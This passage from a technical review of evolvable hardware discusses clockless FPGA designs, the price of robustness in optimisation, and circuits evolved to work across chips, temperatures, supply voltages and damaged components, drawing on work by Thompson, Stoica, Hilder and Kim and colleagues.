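These results show that evolution can still find uses for analogue behaviour in modern chips, but not yet that this gives an advantage over conventional circuits. An ordinary neural network could reach about 87% on the same 32-bit images, and Norman-Tenazas and colleagues left comparisons of size and power with conventional hardware for later. They reported no test on a second board.

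Engineers have begun to design clockless circuits deliberately. In *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip*, Oliveira Gomes and Rontani (2026) built a network of 196 artificial neurons that exchange pulses about 2 nanoseconds long on an ordinary FPGA. It recognised spoken digits with 84.5% accuracy, against 89.3% for the best software version of the same kind of network, and used much less power than conventional digital versions. They made the delays from chains of inverter pairs, each pair adding 560 ± 20 picoseconds. The shortest delay between neurons averaged 11.2 nanoseconds, long enough for a recorder with a resolution of 10 nanoseconds to tell the pulses apart, so a clockless design can evidently have safety margins too.

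Their other design shows how a circuit can use physical timing without depending on the exact timing of one chip. In *Massively Parallel Reinforcement Learning with a Chaotic Reconfigurable Clockless Chip*, Oliveira Gomes and Rontani (2026) wanted many irregular signals as a source of randomness. They connected 1,152 gates in a honeycomb that wraps around at the edges, so that every gate takes its inputs from three neighbours and sends its output back to the same three. All but one are exclusive-OR (XOR) gates, which output 1 if an odd number of their inputs are 1. The remaining gate is an XNOR gate, which gives the opposite output.

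Such a network can never come to rest. Suppose it did, and let *x*<sub>i</sub> be the steady output of gate *i*. Let *b*<sub>i</sub> be 1 for the XNOR gate and 0 for the others. Then, counting only whether totals are odd or even,

$$x_i \equiv \sum_{j\ \text{next to}\ i} x_j + b_i \pmod 2$$

Adding this up over all the gates counts each output three times on the right, because each gate has three neighbours:

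$$\sum_i x_i \equiv 3\sum_i x_i + \sum_i b_i \pmod 2$$

Three times a number is odd exactly when the number itself is odd, so the sum of the *b*<sub>i</sub> would have to be even. But the sum is 1, so there is no steady state.

This argument doesn't depend on gate delays, so it holds for every chip whose gates work. It doesn't prove that the signals will be irregular enough to be useful. For that, Oliveira Gomes and Rontani relied on measurements, including an hour in which the network never settled or began to repeat itself. The design breaks the usual rules on clocks and feedback, but its most important property is the same on every chip.

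### The price of robustness and what it buys

Whether evolution keeps most of its gains when it has to produce robust circuits is a quantitative question. Let *f*(*d*, *e*) be the performance of design *d* in condition *e*, where higher values are better. A condition is a particular combination of chip, temperature, supply voltage and surroundings. *D* is the set of designs the search may consider, and *E* is the operating envelope, which includes the nominal condition *e*<sub>0</sub>.

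The nominal optimum *d*<sub>N</sub> is the best design for the nominal condition:

$$d_N = \arg\max_{d\in D} f(d,e_0)$$

A design's worst-case performance *W*(*d*) is its lowest score anywhere in the envelope. The worst-case optimum *d*<sub>R</sub> is the design for which this lowest score is highest:

$$W(d)=\min_{e\in E} f(d,e), \qquad d_R=\arg\max_{d\in D} W(d)$$

The price of robustness *P* is the nominal performance given up by choosing *d*<sub>R</sub>, and *G* is the gain in worst-case performance:

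$$P=f(d_N,e_0)-f(d_R,e_0), \qquad G=W(d_R)-W(d_N)$$

*P* is at least zero because no design in *D* scores higher than *d*<sub>N</sub> in the nominal condition, and *G* is at least zero because none has a better worst case than *d*<sub>R</sub>. If one design is best in both respects, *P* and *G* are both zero, and robustness requires no loss of nominal performance.

The price of robustness is an idea from the theory of optimisation under uncertainty. Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025) use the same definition in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* and credit the concept to Bertsimas and Sim. They applied it to a column that separates methanol from methyl formate, with uncertainty about the load, the mixture and the chemistry. Five designs optimised for the nominal case could meet their constraints at their planned costs in only 11 to 13 of 28 scenarios,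 even though operators could adjust the heating and flow. Among expensive columns, the price of robustness was zero, because a robust column cost no more to run in the nominal case than a specialised one. Among cheaper columns, the robust ones did cost more to run. Robustness can therefore look free if the cost of spare capacity isn't counted.

Other papers define the term differently. *A Largest Empty Hypersphere Metaheuristic for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty* (2018) compares the best nominal score with the best worst-case score, which in the notation above is *f*(*d*<sub>N</sub>, *e*<sub>0</sub>) − *W*(*d*<sub>R</sub>). This is never smaller than *P*, because it also includes the robust design's drop from nominal to worst conditions. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) gives the usual definition as a ratio and notes that the measure is pessimistic,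 since a design optimised for nominal conditions may never operate under them.

No general rule predicts how much performance robustness sacrifices, so for evolved circuits the loss has to be measured. In 2010, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* described the existing studies as largely empirical and listed as an open problem when robustness sacrifices a little performance and when it sacrifices a lot.

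The result depends on what *f* measures. The tone discriminator's fitness formula did not include the number of cells, so a drop in fitness would not show how many extra cells robustness requires. To measure that, a researcher would set a required accuracy, find the smallest circuit that reaches it in the nominal condition, and compare it with the smallest that reaches it throughout the envelope. The same method works for power or delay, and robustness may greatly increase one of these quantities without increasing another.

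### An invented example

Suppose that a search considers only three designs and that the operating envelope consists of three chips. Chip 1 is the nominal condition. Design C obeys the design rules, while A and B do not. The scores are invented:

| Design | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 85 | 83 | 84 | 83 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A search that tests only on chip 1 picks A. A search that tests on all three chips and scores each design by its worst result picks B. Choosing the more robust design, B, lowers the score on chip 1 by 100 − 85 = 15 points and raises the worst score by 83 − 0 = 83. If the researchers impose the design rules instead, they get C, which scores 30 points lower than A on chip 1 and raises the worst score by only 70.

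Anyone who compared only A with C would conclude that robustness causes a 30-point loss, twice the true figure. The rules cause the other 15 points of that loss because they exclude B, even though it works everywhere.

The table also lets us roughly divide A's 30-point lead over C. B beats C by 15, 13 and 14 points on the three chips, so whatever the rules prevented C from using is worth about the same on each, which looks like a shared effect. The other 15 points appear only on chip 1 and turn into large losses on the other two, as one would expect from a device-specific effect.

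However, the scores don't show the mechanism. B might beat C through cleverer logic, as in the compact multipliers, and A might use none of the effects that B uses. Establishing the cause requires the kind of detailed analysis that Thompson and Layzell did on the tone discriminator.

Whether A's extra 15 points on chip 1 count as a gain depends on who needs the circuit. Someone who owns chip 1 and will never need another loses 15 points by switching to B, while the owners of chips 2 and 3 gain 83 and 54 points. A manufacturer would get A's score of 100 on only one chip in three. Across all three chips, A averages 43 and B averages 84.

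The measured performance lost to robustness also depends on which chip is nominal. If chip 2 were nominal, B would be best on both counts and the loss would be zero, but only because the example contains no design specialised for chip 2. A search on that chip would probably find one, so a fair experiment should evolve specialists on several chips and average the loss.

### Restricting the form or testing across conditions

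Designs B and C are two ways of obtaining a circuit that works everywhere. Gordon and Bentley distinguish them by the kind of knowledge researchers supply. Researchers can build in what they know about the form of reliable circuits, for instance by requiring a clock or banning feedback. Or they can specify only the behaviour they want, test for it in many conditions, and let evolution find circuits that behave that way.

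A rule about form removes designs from *D*, while testing across conditions keeps every design in *D* and changes the score from *f*(*d*, *e*<sub>0</sub>) to *W*(*d*). If the search were perfect and the tests covered the whole envelope, testing would always do at least as well as the rule in the worst case, because the search could still choose any design that obeys the rule.

Rules are useful because tests never cover everything, and how a circuit will behave in untested conditions is a guess. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 input pins, which has 2<sup>80</sup> possible inputs. Trying each one once, at a million a second, would take about 38 billion years. The manufacturer's guarantee for a clocked circuit, however, extends to chips and temperatures that nobody has tried with that circuit.

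A circuit evolved under a sample of conditions can fail badly under the rest. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a three-bit multiplier by testing it on only some of its 64 possible inputs, and the resulting circuits didn't multiply correctly in general. Choosing a new random sample of inputs each generation didn't help. But a multiplier is a hard case, because knowing the answer to one multiplication helps little with another. Temperature and voltage vary smoothly, and a circuit that works at 20 °C and 40 °C will probably work at 30 °C. Differences between chips fall between these two cases, because each chip combines many small variations.

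Thompson and colleagues suggested several ways to test for tolerance: varying the temperature or power supply during evaluation, using several chips, or moving and rotating the circuit on a single chip. Moving and rotating the circuit is the cheapest, but it can't reveal whether the circuit depends on a property that is the same all over one chip and different on the next. They also proposed combining the two approaches by having the genotype force the circuit to contain many copies of the same structure. This restricts the circuit's form and also tests it, because each copy has to work on the silicon where it is placed.

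Rules about form can be less strict than the conventional ones. In the honeycomb of XOR gates, a rule about how many neighbours each gate has and how many gates are of the odd type is enough to guarantee one property on every chip. In the hand-made oscillator of Whitley and colleagues, the rule is that the signal has only one path to follow. Each of these rules excludes fewer designs than requiring a clock would, but also guarantees less.

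### Why a measured price can be zero or negative

Evolution doesn't find exact optima. A researcher has only the designs that two searches happened to find, one run under nominal conditions and one across the envelope. Call them *d*′<sub>N</sub> and *d*′<sub>R</sub>. The measured price is

$$P' = \big[f(d_N,e_0)-f(d'_R,e_0)\big]-\big[f(d_N,e_0)-f(d'_N,e_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is how far the robust design scores below the true nominal optimum. The second is how far the nominal search's result scores below that optimum. Neither bracket can be negative, but their difference can. In the invented example, suppose the nominal search missed A and stopped at a design that scores 80 on chip 1, while the robust search found B. The measured price would be 80 − 85 = −5. If the nominal search had stopped at B, the measured price would be zero. In both cases the true price is 15.

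This can easily happen. Researchers often start the robust search from the final population of a nominal one, so it benefits from the earlier trials as well as its own. Varied conditions may also make the search easier. Thompson and colleagues argued that noise in the tests can help evolution by blurring the differences in score between similar circuits, which smooths rugged regions of the search space. A negative price is therefore evidence that the nominal search was weak, and a price of zero may be as well.

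Lucky measurements cause the opposite error. The oscillator that scored 1 in a lucky second would make the nominal optimum look far better than it was, so any robust design would seem to sacrifice much more performance than it had. Measuring the winners again, for longer, removes most of this error. Experimenters could remove most of the rest by giving both searches the same number of trials, repeating each search several times, and using the best nominal score from any run as the reference.

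The worst case is harder to measure, because a handful of chips will rarely include the worst one. If someone tests a finished design on *n* randomly chosen chips, the next random chip is equally likely to rank anywhere among the *n* + 1, so the chance that it does worse than all the others is 1/(*n* + 1). After a test on five chips, that chance is one in six, and about 167 of the next 1,000 chips would be expected to do worse than the worst of the five. If evolution used the same five chips to choose the design, the number is probably higher, so a fair test needs chips that played no part in the search.

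## Evolving circuits for many chips and for manufacture

The score used to evolve Thompson's tone discriminator did not reward circuits for working on other chips or at other temperatures. In later experiments, Thompson and others tested the evolving circuits on different chips, at different temperatures and under different conditions of use, and the resulting circuits no longer used some of the physical effects that evolution had exploited before.

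### The tone task on several chips

In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, Thompson (1998) tested each candidate circuit on several chips and at different temperatures. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) trace this approach to Horrocks, who in 1996 scored simulated analogue circuits by their average fitness under many manufacturing variations.

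Averaging a circuit's scores across chips can hide a failure on one of them. A circuit that scores 100 on three chips and 0 on a fourth averages 75, which beats a circuit that scores 74 on all four. Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, avoided this by using the worst chip's score when they again evolved circuits for the tone task. Silva and Floriano (2009), two students at the University of São Paulo, analysed that experiment in detail in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*.

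The experiment used four XC6216 chips, which differed in manufacturer, temperature, power supply and the interface through which the computer loaded them. On each chip the circuit occupied a different region of 10 by 10 cells. All four chips received the same random sequence of 100-millisecond bursts, half of them at 1 kHz and half at 10 kHz. As before, an analogue integrator averaged each chip's output voltage over each burst. The score of chip *c* was

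$$E^c=\frac{1}{2T}\left|\sum_{t\in S_1} i^c_t-\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i^c_t\right|-Q^c$$

and the fitness of the circuit was the lowest of the four:

$$F=\min_{c=1,\dots,4}E^c$$

Here *T* is the number of bursts and *i*<sup>c</sup><sub>t</sub> is the integrator's reading on chip *c* for burst *t*. The term *Q*<sup>c</sup> is a penalty for a noisy output:

$$Q^c=\frac{w}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(R^c(t)-1,\;0\big)$$

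*R*<sup>c</sup>(*t*) counts how often the output dropped from high to low during burst *t*, up to a maximum of 255. One drop carries no penalty, because a correct output may have to change level once when the tone changes. The weight *w* started at zero, so early circuits were not penalised for noise. The original experiment had no such penalty, and a brief spike in half a second of output would hardly have changed its score.

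The search was also simpler than the original one. It kept a single circuit instead of a population of 50 and made three random changes at a time. Each change picked one of the 100 cells, then one of its ten multiplexers, and made that multiplexer select a different input. Silva and Floriano (2009) explain in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, the slides of a talk, that the computer undid the changes if the score fell. The starting circuit came from a random search for any circuit that did better than a trivial one. The method relied on drift along neutral networks of equally good circuits.

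The extra chips did not lengthen the tests themselves, because all four ran them at the same time. Some of the chips could load a configuration only through a slow serial link, so the computer rewrote only the settings that had changed.

Silva and Floriano report that the finished circuit worked well on all the chips and in all the conditions. It made no unwanted transitions in 24 hours, and cooling to −50 °C did not disturb it. The original circuit had begun to make errors by the time it cooled to 23.5 °C.

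The robust circuit responds more slowly when the tone changes. Its output takes several cycles of the input to follow, whereas the original needed only one pulse. At 1 kHz, that is several milliseconds instead of about half a millisecond. But there was little selection pressure to remove this delay, because an output that is wrong for three cycles of the 1 kHz tone is wrong for only 3% of a burst, which barely lowers the score. A faster circuit might therefore have been just as robust.

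### A clocked circuit that still breaks the rules

Thompson and Layzell also gave the chips a 6 MHz clock signal from one external crystal. In each cell, a multiplexer determined whether the output came from the flip-flop or directly from the logic. A circuit could therefore use the clock in some cells and not in others, and the one that evolved did use it.

Even with a 6 MHz clock, the circuit still has to bridge a large gap in time scale. The clock ticks every 167 nanoseconds, so the 10 kHz wave stays high for 300 ticks and the 1 kHz wave for 3,000. But the circuit now has a reference that hardly changes with temperature and is the same for every chip.

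According to Silva and Floriano, the central mechanism is an oscillator made of only three cells. For one tone, it changes state an odd number of times and so ends in the opposite state from the one it started in. For the other, it ends in the state it started in. The signal therefore alternates from one input cycle to the next for the first tone and stays constant for the second. The remaining cells delay the signal that returns to the oscillator, and this delay corrects the pattern into a steady output for both tones.

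Thompson and Layzell tested the design in the circuit simulator PSpice. They described each component by its logic function and the time a signal takes to pass through it, and used clean binary signals. The simulated circuit worked without fine adjustment of the delays, so the robust circuit needs only logic, approximate delays and the crystal. This is the experiment's most informative result, because no simulation of the original circuit had distinguished the tones.

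The simulation's slowness is also a reason to evolve on real chips, even when the result turns out to be digital. On a 233 MHz Pentium, the simulation ran more than 60,000 times slower than the circuit, so a single 100-millisecond burst would take it about 1.7 hours.

A conventional designer still wouldn't approve the circuit. Its internal signals contain many brief transients, which design rules normally keep from having any effect. Simulation also showed that the input to one cell's flip-flop sometimes changes too close to a clock tick, which makes the stored value uncertain. Engineers take care to prevent this. The fault occurs only where a feedback signal enters the cell, and the circuit works despite it. Thompson suggested from results like these that evolution can find digital, and therefore portable, circuits outside the range of digital designs people consider.

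It's harder to say why the dependence on unmodelled physics disappeared. The experiment made two important changes to the original, scoring circuits on four chips and supplying a clock. A clock might have led evolution towards digital solutions even on a single chip. Four chips without a clock might have produced a robust circuit that used gate delays in some way nobody has thought of. Separating the two causes would require several runs on one chip with a clock and several on four chips without one.

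The clock also means that the robust circuit's size can't be compared directly with the original's 32 cells, which Thompson (1997) described as a highly efficient design. The original had to produce its own timing from unclocked cells. The robust circuit could use a flip-flop in every cell, and its most precise part, the crystal, was outside the chip and isn't included in its cell count. The two circuits also had to meet different standards for noise.

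A fair comparison would be with a conventional circuit that has the same clock. An eight-bit counter divides 6 MHz by 256 to give one tick every 43 microseconds, within the range of 30 to 45 microseconds that suits a simple sampling circuit for these tones. On paper, the counter takes about 15 cells and the sampler about seven, or 22 in total before wiring. This circuit should also work on any chip of the type. An evolved circuit with the same clock would have to use fewer than about two dozen cells to save any.

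Silva and Floriano mention no test on a fifth chip, and they don't say how cold the coldest chip was during evolution, so −50 °C may not have been a new condition. Four chips are also a small sample. Even for a design chosen without using them, the next random chip would have a one in five chance of doing worse than all four. The simulation partly makes up for this because it is effectively a test on a fifth chip without the individual quirks of the other four. A circuit that depended on those quirks would have failed it.

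### Gates that passed their tests and failed in use

Robustness matters more when a circuit will be manufactured, because nobody can reconfigure a finished chip. Stoica's group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California evolved logic gates from individual transistors in simulation, intending to have them manufactured. They found that evolved designs, both their own and other researchers', normally failed outside the conditions and simulation model in which they had evolved. Some failed under ordinary conditions that an engineer would hardly think to list.

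An evolved OR gate failed because its inputs had been tested in only one order during evolution. An OR gate's output should be 1 whenever at least one of its two inputs is 1. The simulator applied the input pairs 00, 10, 01 and 11, in that order, so the output had to rise once but never fall. The evolved gate's output rose promptly, but when Stoica and colleagues later tried other sequences, it fell very slowly.

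The remedy was to apply the input pairs in an order that includes every relevant change. For the OR gate, the sequence 00, 10, 00, 01, 00, 11, 00 makes the output rise three times and fall three times. If each step lasts equally long, this makes each simulated test 75% longer.

An evolved AND gate worked when its load was a fixed capacitor, but when it had to drive a copy of itself, its output no longer reached the proper voltage. The transistors used here have an insulated control terminal, which draws almost no steady current, and a source and a drain, between which the controlled current flows. The evolved gate received its inputs at sources and drains, so whatever supplied those inputs also had to supply current.

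Stoica and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They tested each circuit with a copy of itself attached, which checks both how well the circuit drives others and how easily others can drive it. They also allowed inputs to connect only to gate terminals, which shortened the evolution of gates that could drive one another by almost a factor of ten. For their final circuit, they imposed this restriction during evolution and ran the slower test only at the end.

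Restricting the circuits' form clearly helped this search, which had spent most of its time on circuits that the rule excludes. But the rule also excludes pass-transistor logic, in which engineers deliberately feed signals through sources and drains, and which can make multiplexers and exclusive-OR gates very compact. It excludes even those pass-transistor circuits with enough amplification at the output to drive a copy of themselves.

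Another failure involved time scale. A NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, behaved correctly when its inputs changed over microseconds but incorrectly when they changed over seconds. Stoica and colleagues evolved several circuits that worked only if the inputs switched before stored charge drained away. A human designer assumes that a gate should also work when its inputs stay constant, but the score did not test this.

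Testing only at slow speeds causes the opposite problem, because evolution then produces slow gates. The group solved this by simulating a long period in small steps, which let them check in one test both whether the output held its level and how quickly it changed. This made every evaluation take more computation.

The same group described another slow gate in *On Polymorphic Circuits and Their Design using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues). It produced the right logic levels, which was all the experiment required. The group commented, "If we don't ask for it, evolution will not volunteer a solution". Evolution can produce a fast or robust circuit when the test doesn't explicitly require one, but only by luck or because something else in the test favours it.

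To reduce testing time, the group used a method they call mixtrinsic evolution. Some candidates go through a fast, simple test and others through a slow, thorough one, or a candidate's descendants face different tests in different generations. One version alternates between simulation and real hardware. A design that exploits a flaw in the simulator does badly on the chip, and one that exploits a quirk of the chip does badly in the simulator, so both kinds die out over enough generations. This takes less time than scoring each candidate by its worst result, because candidates don't all have to go through every test, but a fragile design can survive for a while if it happens to get the easy test.

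### A gate that changes function with its supply voltage

The circuit the group had manufactured is a gate that computes NAND at a supply voltage of 3.3 volts and NOR at 1.8 volts. A NOR gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. Chip designers use such two-function gates as spares in processors, for example, so that they can correct a mistake later by changing only the wiring.

The obvious way to build a gate that can switch between NAND and NOR is to make one of each and add a multiplexer to choose between them. In standard technology, each gate takes four transistors, so the pair takes eight before the multiplexer. The evolved gate has six in total. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the multiplexed version switches with a separate control signal rather than the supply voltage. Stoica and colleagues knew of no conventional design that changed function with the supply voltage.

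They evolved the gate with populations of typically 40 circuits over 400 generations, or about 16,000 evaluations. Circuits started with three or four transistors and could grow to 30 components. The genotype specified each transistor's type, connections, width and length. If a point in a circuit was connected to nothing else, the program added a transistor there, so circuits grew partly as a side effect of these repairs.

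Each candidate had to respond correctly, over 1.5 simulated seconds, to every input change that should alter the output. The group used a simplified transistor model in these simulations to save time. The finished design then passed checks with the manufacturer's full model and with a model of another 0.5-micrometre process.

A factory made the gate in a 0.5-micrometre process, and measurements on the chip agreed well with the simulation. According to the group, this was the first fabricated circuit whose structure had evolved. The search used 1 kHz signals and a fairly heavy load of 40 picofarads, but the gate also worked at 1 MHz with a load of 1 picofarad, roughly equivalent to driving four similar gates.

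The search tested candidates only at the nominal temperature and supply voltages, but the finished gate also passed tests, apparently simulated, at −20 °C and 200 °C and with the supply 10% above or below its nominal value. This gate was the best circuit the search found, so robustness to temperature and voltage required no apparent sacrifice in this case. The result wasn't a fluke, since most of the group's circuits evolved with partial testing passed the same checks. Some failed, and only testing could identify them.

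By contrast, the tone discriminator also evolved near one temperature but failed less than 12 °C away. The difference is partly due to the medium, because the simulated transistors had no individual quirks or stray coupling for evolution to exploit. The requirements for input order and long time scales had also removed circuits that depended on delicate timing or stored charge, and those circuits are probably the most sensitive to temperature. Tests for one kind of robustness may therefore also provide some of another.

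The gate is part of a larger family. Stoica's group uses the term polymorphic for circuits that change function when a physical condition changes, without any switch that selects between separate modules. Stoica and colleagues evolved several others:

| Control | Functions |
|---|---|
| Temperature, with free wiring | AND at 27 °C, OR at 125 °C |
| Temperature, on a programmable transistor array | AND at 5 °C, OR at 90 °C |
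| Separate control voltage | OR at 0 V, XOR at 1.5 V, AND at 3.3 V |
| Supply voltage | AND at 1.2 V, OR at 3.3 V |

The gate with three functions uses ten transistors. Multi-function gates already existed, and the group cites a patented four-transistor circuit that computes three functions. The new idea was to use temperature or supply voltage to switch between functions. A circuit could then change its behaviour automatically when a battery runs low. Since every gate on a chip shares the same supply, a change of voltage can also switch a very large circuit almost instantly, whereas reloading a million-gate programmable chip takes a fraction of a second.

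These gates exploit the dependence on temperature and voltage that conventional designers try to suppress. They rely on properties that all transistors of the type share, so the effect can be the same on every chip. The drawback is that each function works over a narrower range of temperatures or voltages. A gate that is AND at 27 °C and OR at 125 °C can't have one guaranteed function across that range, and its output must be unreliable somewhere in between. The NAND/NOR gate passed its tests within 10% of each supply voltage (1.62 to 1.98 volts and 2.97 to 3.63 volts), but it has to change function between those bands. An engineer who used it couldn't freely lower the supply voltage to save power.

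### Transistors that differ atom by atom

In a 0.5-micrometre process, two neighbouring transistors of the same design are nearly alike. Below about 50 nanometres they can differ considerably, because so few atoms are involved. Manufacturers add impurity atoms, called dopants, to control how silicon conducts, and the number and position of these atoms vary randomly between transistors. The edges of the transistor's features are also slightly ragged. Tighter manufacturing control can't remove all of this variation.

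Hilder's doctoral thesis, *Evolving Variability Tolerant Logic* (2010), used a genetic algorithm to make ordinary logic gates less sensitive to random variation. The algorithm started from standard cells, the ready-made gates from which engineers assemble most digital chips, and adjusted the dimensions of their transistors. A simulator then estimated how the variation affected each cell's delay and power consumption.

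Changing a transistor's size affects several quantities at once. As a common approximation, random differences in threshold voltage have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{V_{th}}\approx\frac{A}{\sqrt{WL}}$$

where *W* and *L* are the width and length of the transistor's gate terminal and *A* is a constant of the manufacturing process. A larger transistor averages over more atoms. From the formula for gate delay given earlier, a small change in threshold voltage changes the delay by a fraction of about

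$$\frac{\Delta T_{pd}}{T_{pd}}\approx\frac{a\,\Delta V_{th}}{V_{dd}-V_{th}}$$

where *a* is the exponent in that formula. Suppose, for illustration, that the supply is 1.0 volt, the threshold is 0.3 volts with a standard deviation of 30 millivolts, and *a* is 1.3. The delay then has a standard deviation of about 5.6%. Doubling the width of every transistor reduces this to about 3.9%. But each gate now has twice the capacitance to charge, so it uses about twice as much energy per change of output. The average delay stays roughly the same, since each transistor also delivers about twice the current.

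Uniform widening is therefore an inefficient way to reduce the spread. It is better to widen only the transistors whose variation matters most, and perhaps to narrow others. Finding the right combination is difficult because a wider transistor speeds up its own output but slows down the gate that drives it. Evolutionary search suits this problem because it needs only to measure the results.

Hilder scored delay, power and other characteristics as separate objectives. With several objectives, there is usually no single best cell, because one cell is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This kind of search produces a set of cells that no other cell beats in this sense, and an engineer can choose a fast, low-power or consistent cell from the set. Robustness is then one more objective to trade against the others, and the engineer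 can see how much a cell sacrifices for it before choosing that cell.

For two-input gates, the method reduced the statistical spread in both delay and power. Confirming this required simulating many random versions of each design on computing clusters. Part of the burden of robustness was therefore extra computation during the search, though a manufacturer would need to do this only once for a cell that appears millions of times.

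Hilder also evolved larger circuits by representing each one as a grid of interconnected gates. The resulting multipliers and display drivers were competitive with human designs, and the multiplier had a smaller spread in delay. Random variations partly cancel along a chain of gates, so a smaller circuit isn't automatically more consistent. If ten gates in a row vary independently, the relative spread of their total delay is about a third of that for one gate. An evolved design that shortens the chain may therefore be faster on average but vary more in percentage terms.

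### Which physical effects survived

A circuit that relies on an effect specific to one device will fail when tested on enough different devices, and none of these circuits appears to rely on one. In Hilder's work, the differences between individual transistors are only a nuisance. Evolution could not exploit a particular arrangement of dopant atoms, because every simulated copy of a design had a different one.

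An effect has to be common to all the chips, and it also has to be steady enough under all the conditions unless the circuit can correct for its drift. Every XC6216 may have the slow timing effect that the original tone discriminator used, but 12 °C of warming more than doubled the frequency above which that circuit's output was steadily high. At that rate, the shift would exceed a factor of ten within about 40 °C. The two tones are only a factor of ten apart, so a timer based on this effect could not separate them across the range from room temperature down to −50 °C.

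Gate delay meets this standard when a circuit needs the delay to be only roughly right. The robust tone discriminator worked in simulation with gate delays that nobody had finely adjusted, and it could rely on the crystal for precise timing.

Every chip can store charge, and engineers routinely use this in computer memory, where a circuit refreshes the charge many times a second before it leaks away. The evolved gates stopped using stored charge because a general-purpose gate must hold its output indefinitely. A gate that received only fast-changing signals could have kept using it, and might have been smaller as a result. The sacrifice would then come from the broad specification, since the effect is the same on every chip.

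The NAND/NOR gate makes use of transistors' dependence on supply voltage, which persisted when the design was transferred to silicon. The effect is large and the manufacturer's models describe it well, but engineers are supposed to ignore it under design rules. The gate is therefore the clearest example here of an unconventional saving that doesn't depend on a particular chip.

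## Evolved circuits that tolerate damaged parts and noise

Thompson and Stoica's groups evolved circuits for chips that differed from one another but had no broken parts. Keeping a circuit working after a part breaks, or while every part adds noise to its signals, is harder. Engineers usually add spare copies, such as three copies of a circuit with a vote between them, which takes up more chip area. Evolution can instead search for a circuit in which no single part is vital. Some researchers report that this takes few or no extra components, but they also measured lower accuracy, longer delays or more computing time.

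### Tolerance that the score doesn't ask for

Evolution favours designs that survive mutation. This may explain the tone discriminator's small size, but it can also draw a population away from the best design. Thompson showed this in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* (1995) using strings of five bits. The string 00000 scored 10, but every string within three bit-flips of it scored zero. The string 11111 scored only 9, but the five strings one flip away from it scored 5 each. Thompson ran an evolutionary algorithm 100 times for 200 generations, starting each run with 30 copies of 00000. The population nearly always moved to 11111 and its neighbours.

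The mutation rate explains the move. Each bit flipped with probability 1/5, so a copy had a chance of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 of staying intact and a chance of 0.41 of changing in exactly one place. The expected score of a mutated copy is therefore about

$$0.33\times 10\approx 3.3 \quad\text{for } 00000, \qquad 0.33\times 9+0.41\times 5\approx 5.0 \quad\text{for } 11111.$$

The population lost a point of peak performance but gained a tolerance that the score did not measure. Thompson had switched off the rule that copies the best candidate unchanged. With the rule on, he got a similar result only if he added more than 10% noise to the scores or made the two peaks equally high.

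In a chip whose configuration bits are the genotype, a memory bit stuck at the wrong value has the same effect as a mutation, so an evolved circuit should tolerate some such faults. But the benefit may be small. On random fitness landscapes of 20-bit strings, a mutation reduced the fitness of evolved strings only 5% less than it reduced the fitness of other equally fit strings.

To increase tolerance, Thompson proposed testing candidate circuits with faults present. In *Evolved fault tolerance in evolvable hardware*, Canham and Tyrrell (2002) did this for an oscillator on a Xilinx FPGA and measured a twelvefold increase in fault tolerance over a control circuit. This figure measures the benefit of testing with faults, but not any drawbacks.

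### Filters with one damaged component

Kim, Wong and Lipson measured both in *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits* (2009). They evolved low-pass filters, which let slow signals through and block fast ones. The output had to be 1 volt up to 1 kHz and zero above 2 kHz. A filter could contain resistors, capacitors and inductors, joined at up to ten points, called nodes.

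Components often fail only partly, so Kim and colleagues modelled damage by adding a resistor, either in parallel with a component to let current bypass it (a partial short) or in series to obstruct the current (a partial disconnection). The damage level runs from 0 to 2. For disconnections, it is the added resistance in kilohms. For shorts, it is one divided by that resistance, so level 2 means a resistor of 0.5 kilohms. At each level, they simulated damage to every component in turn, except the source and load resistors, and recorded the worst result.

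Testing every level would have taken too long, so Kim and colleagues sampled only one or two in each search. They ran each version of the search five times, with 20 parents and 10,000 generations. They merged identical components connected in series or in parallel so that a circuit couldn't become tolerant just by including spares.

The best filters had about 9 or 10 components, whether or not the search had included damage. With a 0.5-kilohm short, the filter evolved for shorts degraded by 6.27%, measured by the area under its frequency response. With a 2-kilohm disconnection, the filter evolved for disconnections degraded by 3.52%. The filter evolved without damage stopped working under the short and degraded severely under the disconnection. The robust filters also withstood damage better than two textbook designs and a filter that Koza's group had evolved. Kim and colleagues concluded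 that robustness does not have to make a circuit much more complex.

They then built some of the filters, using the nearest standard component values instead of the exact ones from the simulation. The robust filters behaved much as they had in simulation. The group had also evolved filters to be fragile so that they would reveal tampering, and using standard values changed their performance. Designing for damage therefore seems to have made the robust filters easier to build from ordinary parts.

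### What the filters lost in accuracy

The component count leaves out how well the robust filters worked before any damage. Kim and colleagues compared each filter's output with the ideal at 101 frequencies and calculated its fitness as

$$f=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{101} C_i\,|e_i|},\qquad C_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |e_i|\le 0.01\\ 10 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the error in volts at frequency *i*, and any error above 10 millivolts is multiplied by ten. A fitness of 0.30 means a total weighted error of about 3.3 volts, and a fitness of 0.02 means about 50 volts. For a 1-volt signal, the unweighted error averages 3 to 12 millivolts per frequency at a fitness of 0.30 and 50 to 60 millivolts at 0.02.

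For each version of the search, the results give the highest and lowest worst-component fitness anywhere on the damage scale, and the total over 101 levels:

| Fault | Damage levels in the score | Highest fitness | Lowest fitness | Total over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | none | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.63 |
| Short | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.81 |
| Short | 0.7 and 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 2.88 |
| Short | 0 and 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 3.11 |
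| Short | 0 and a random level | 0.16 | 0.01 | 2.14 |
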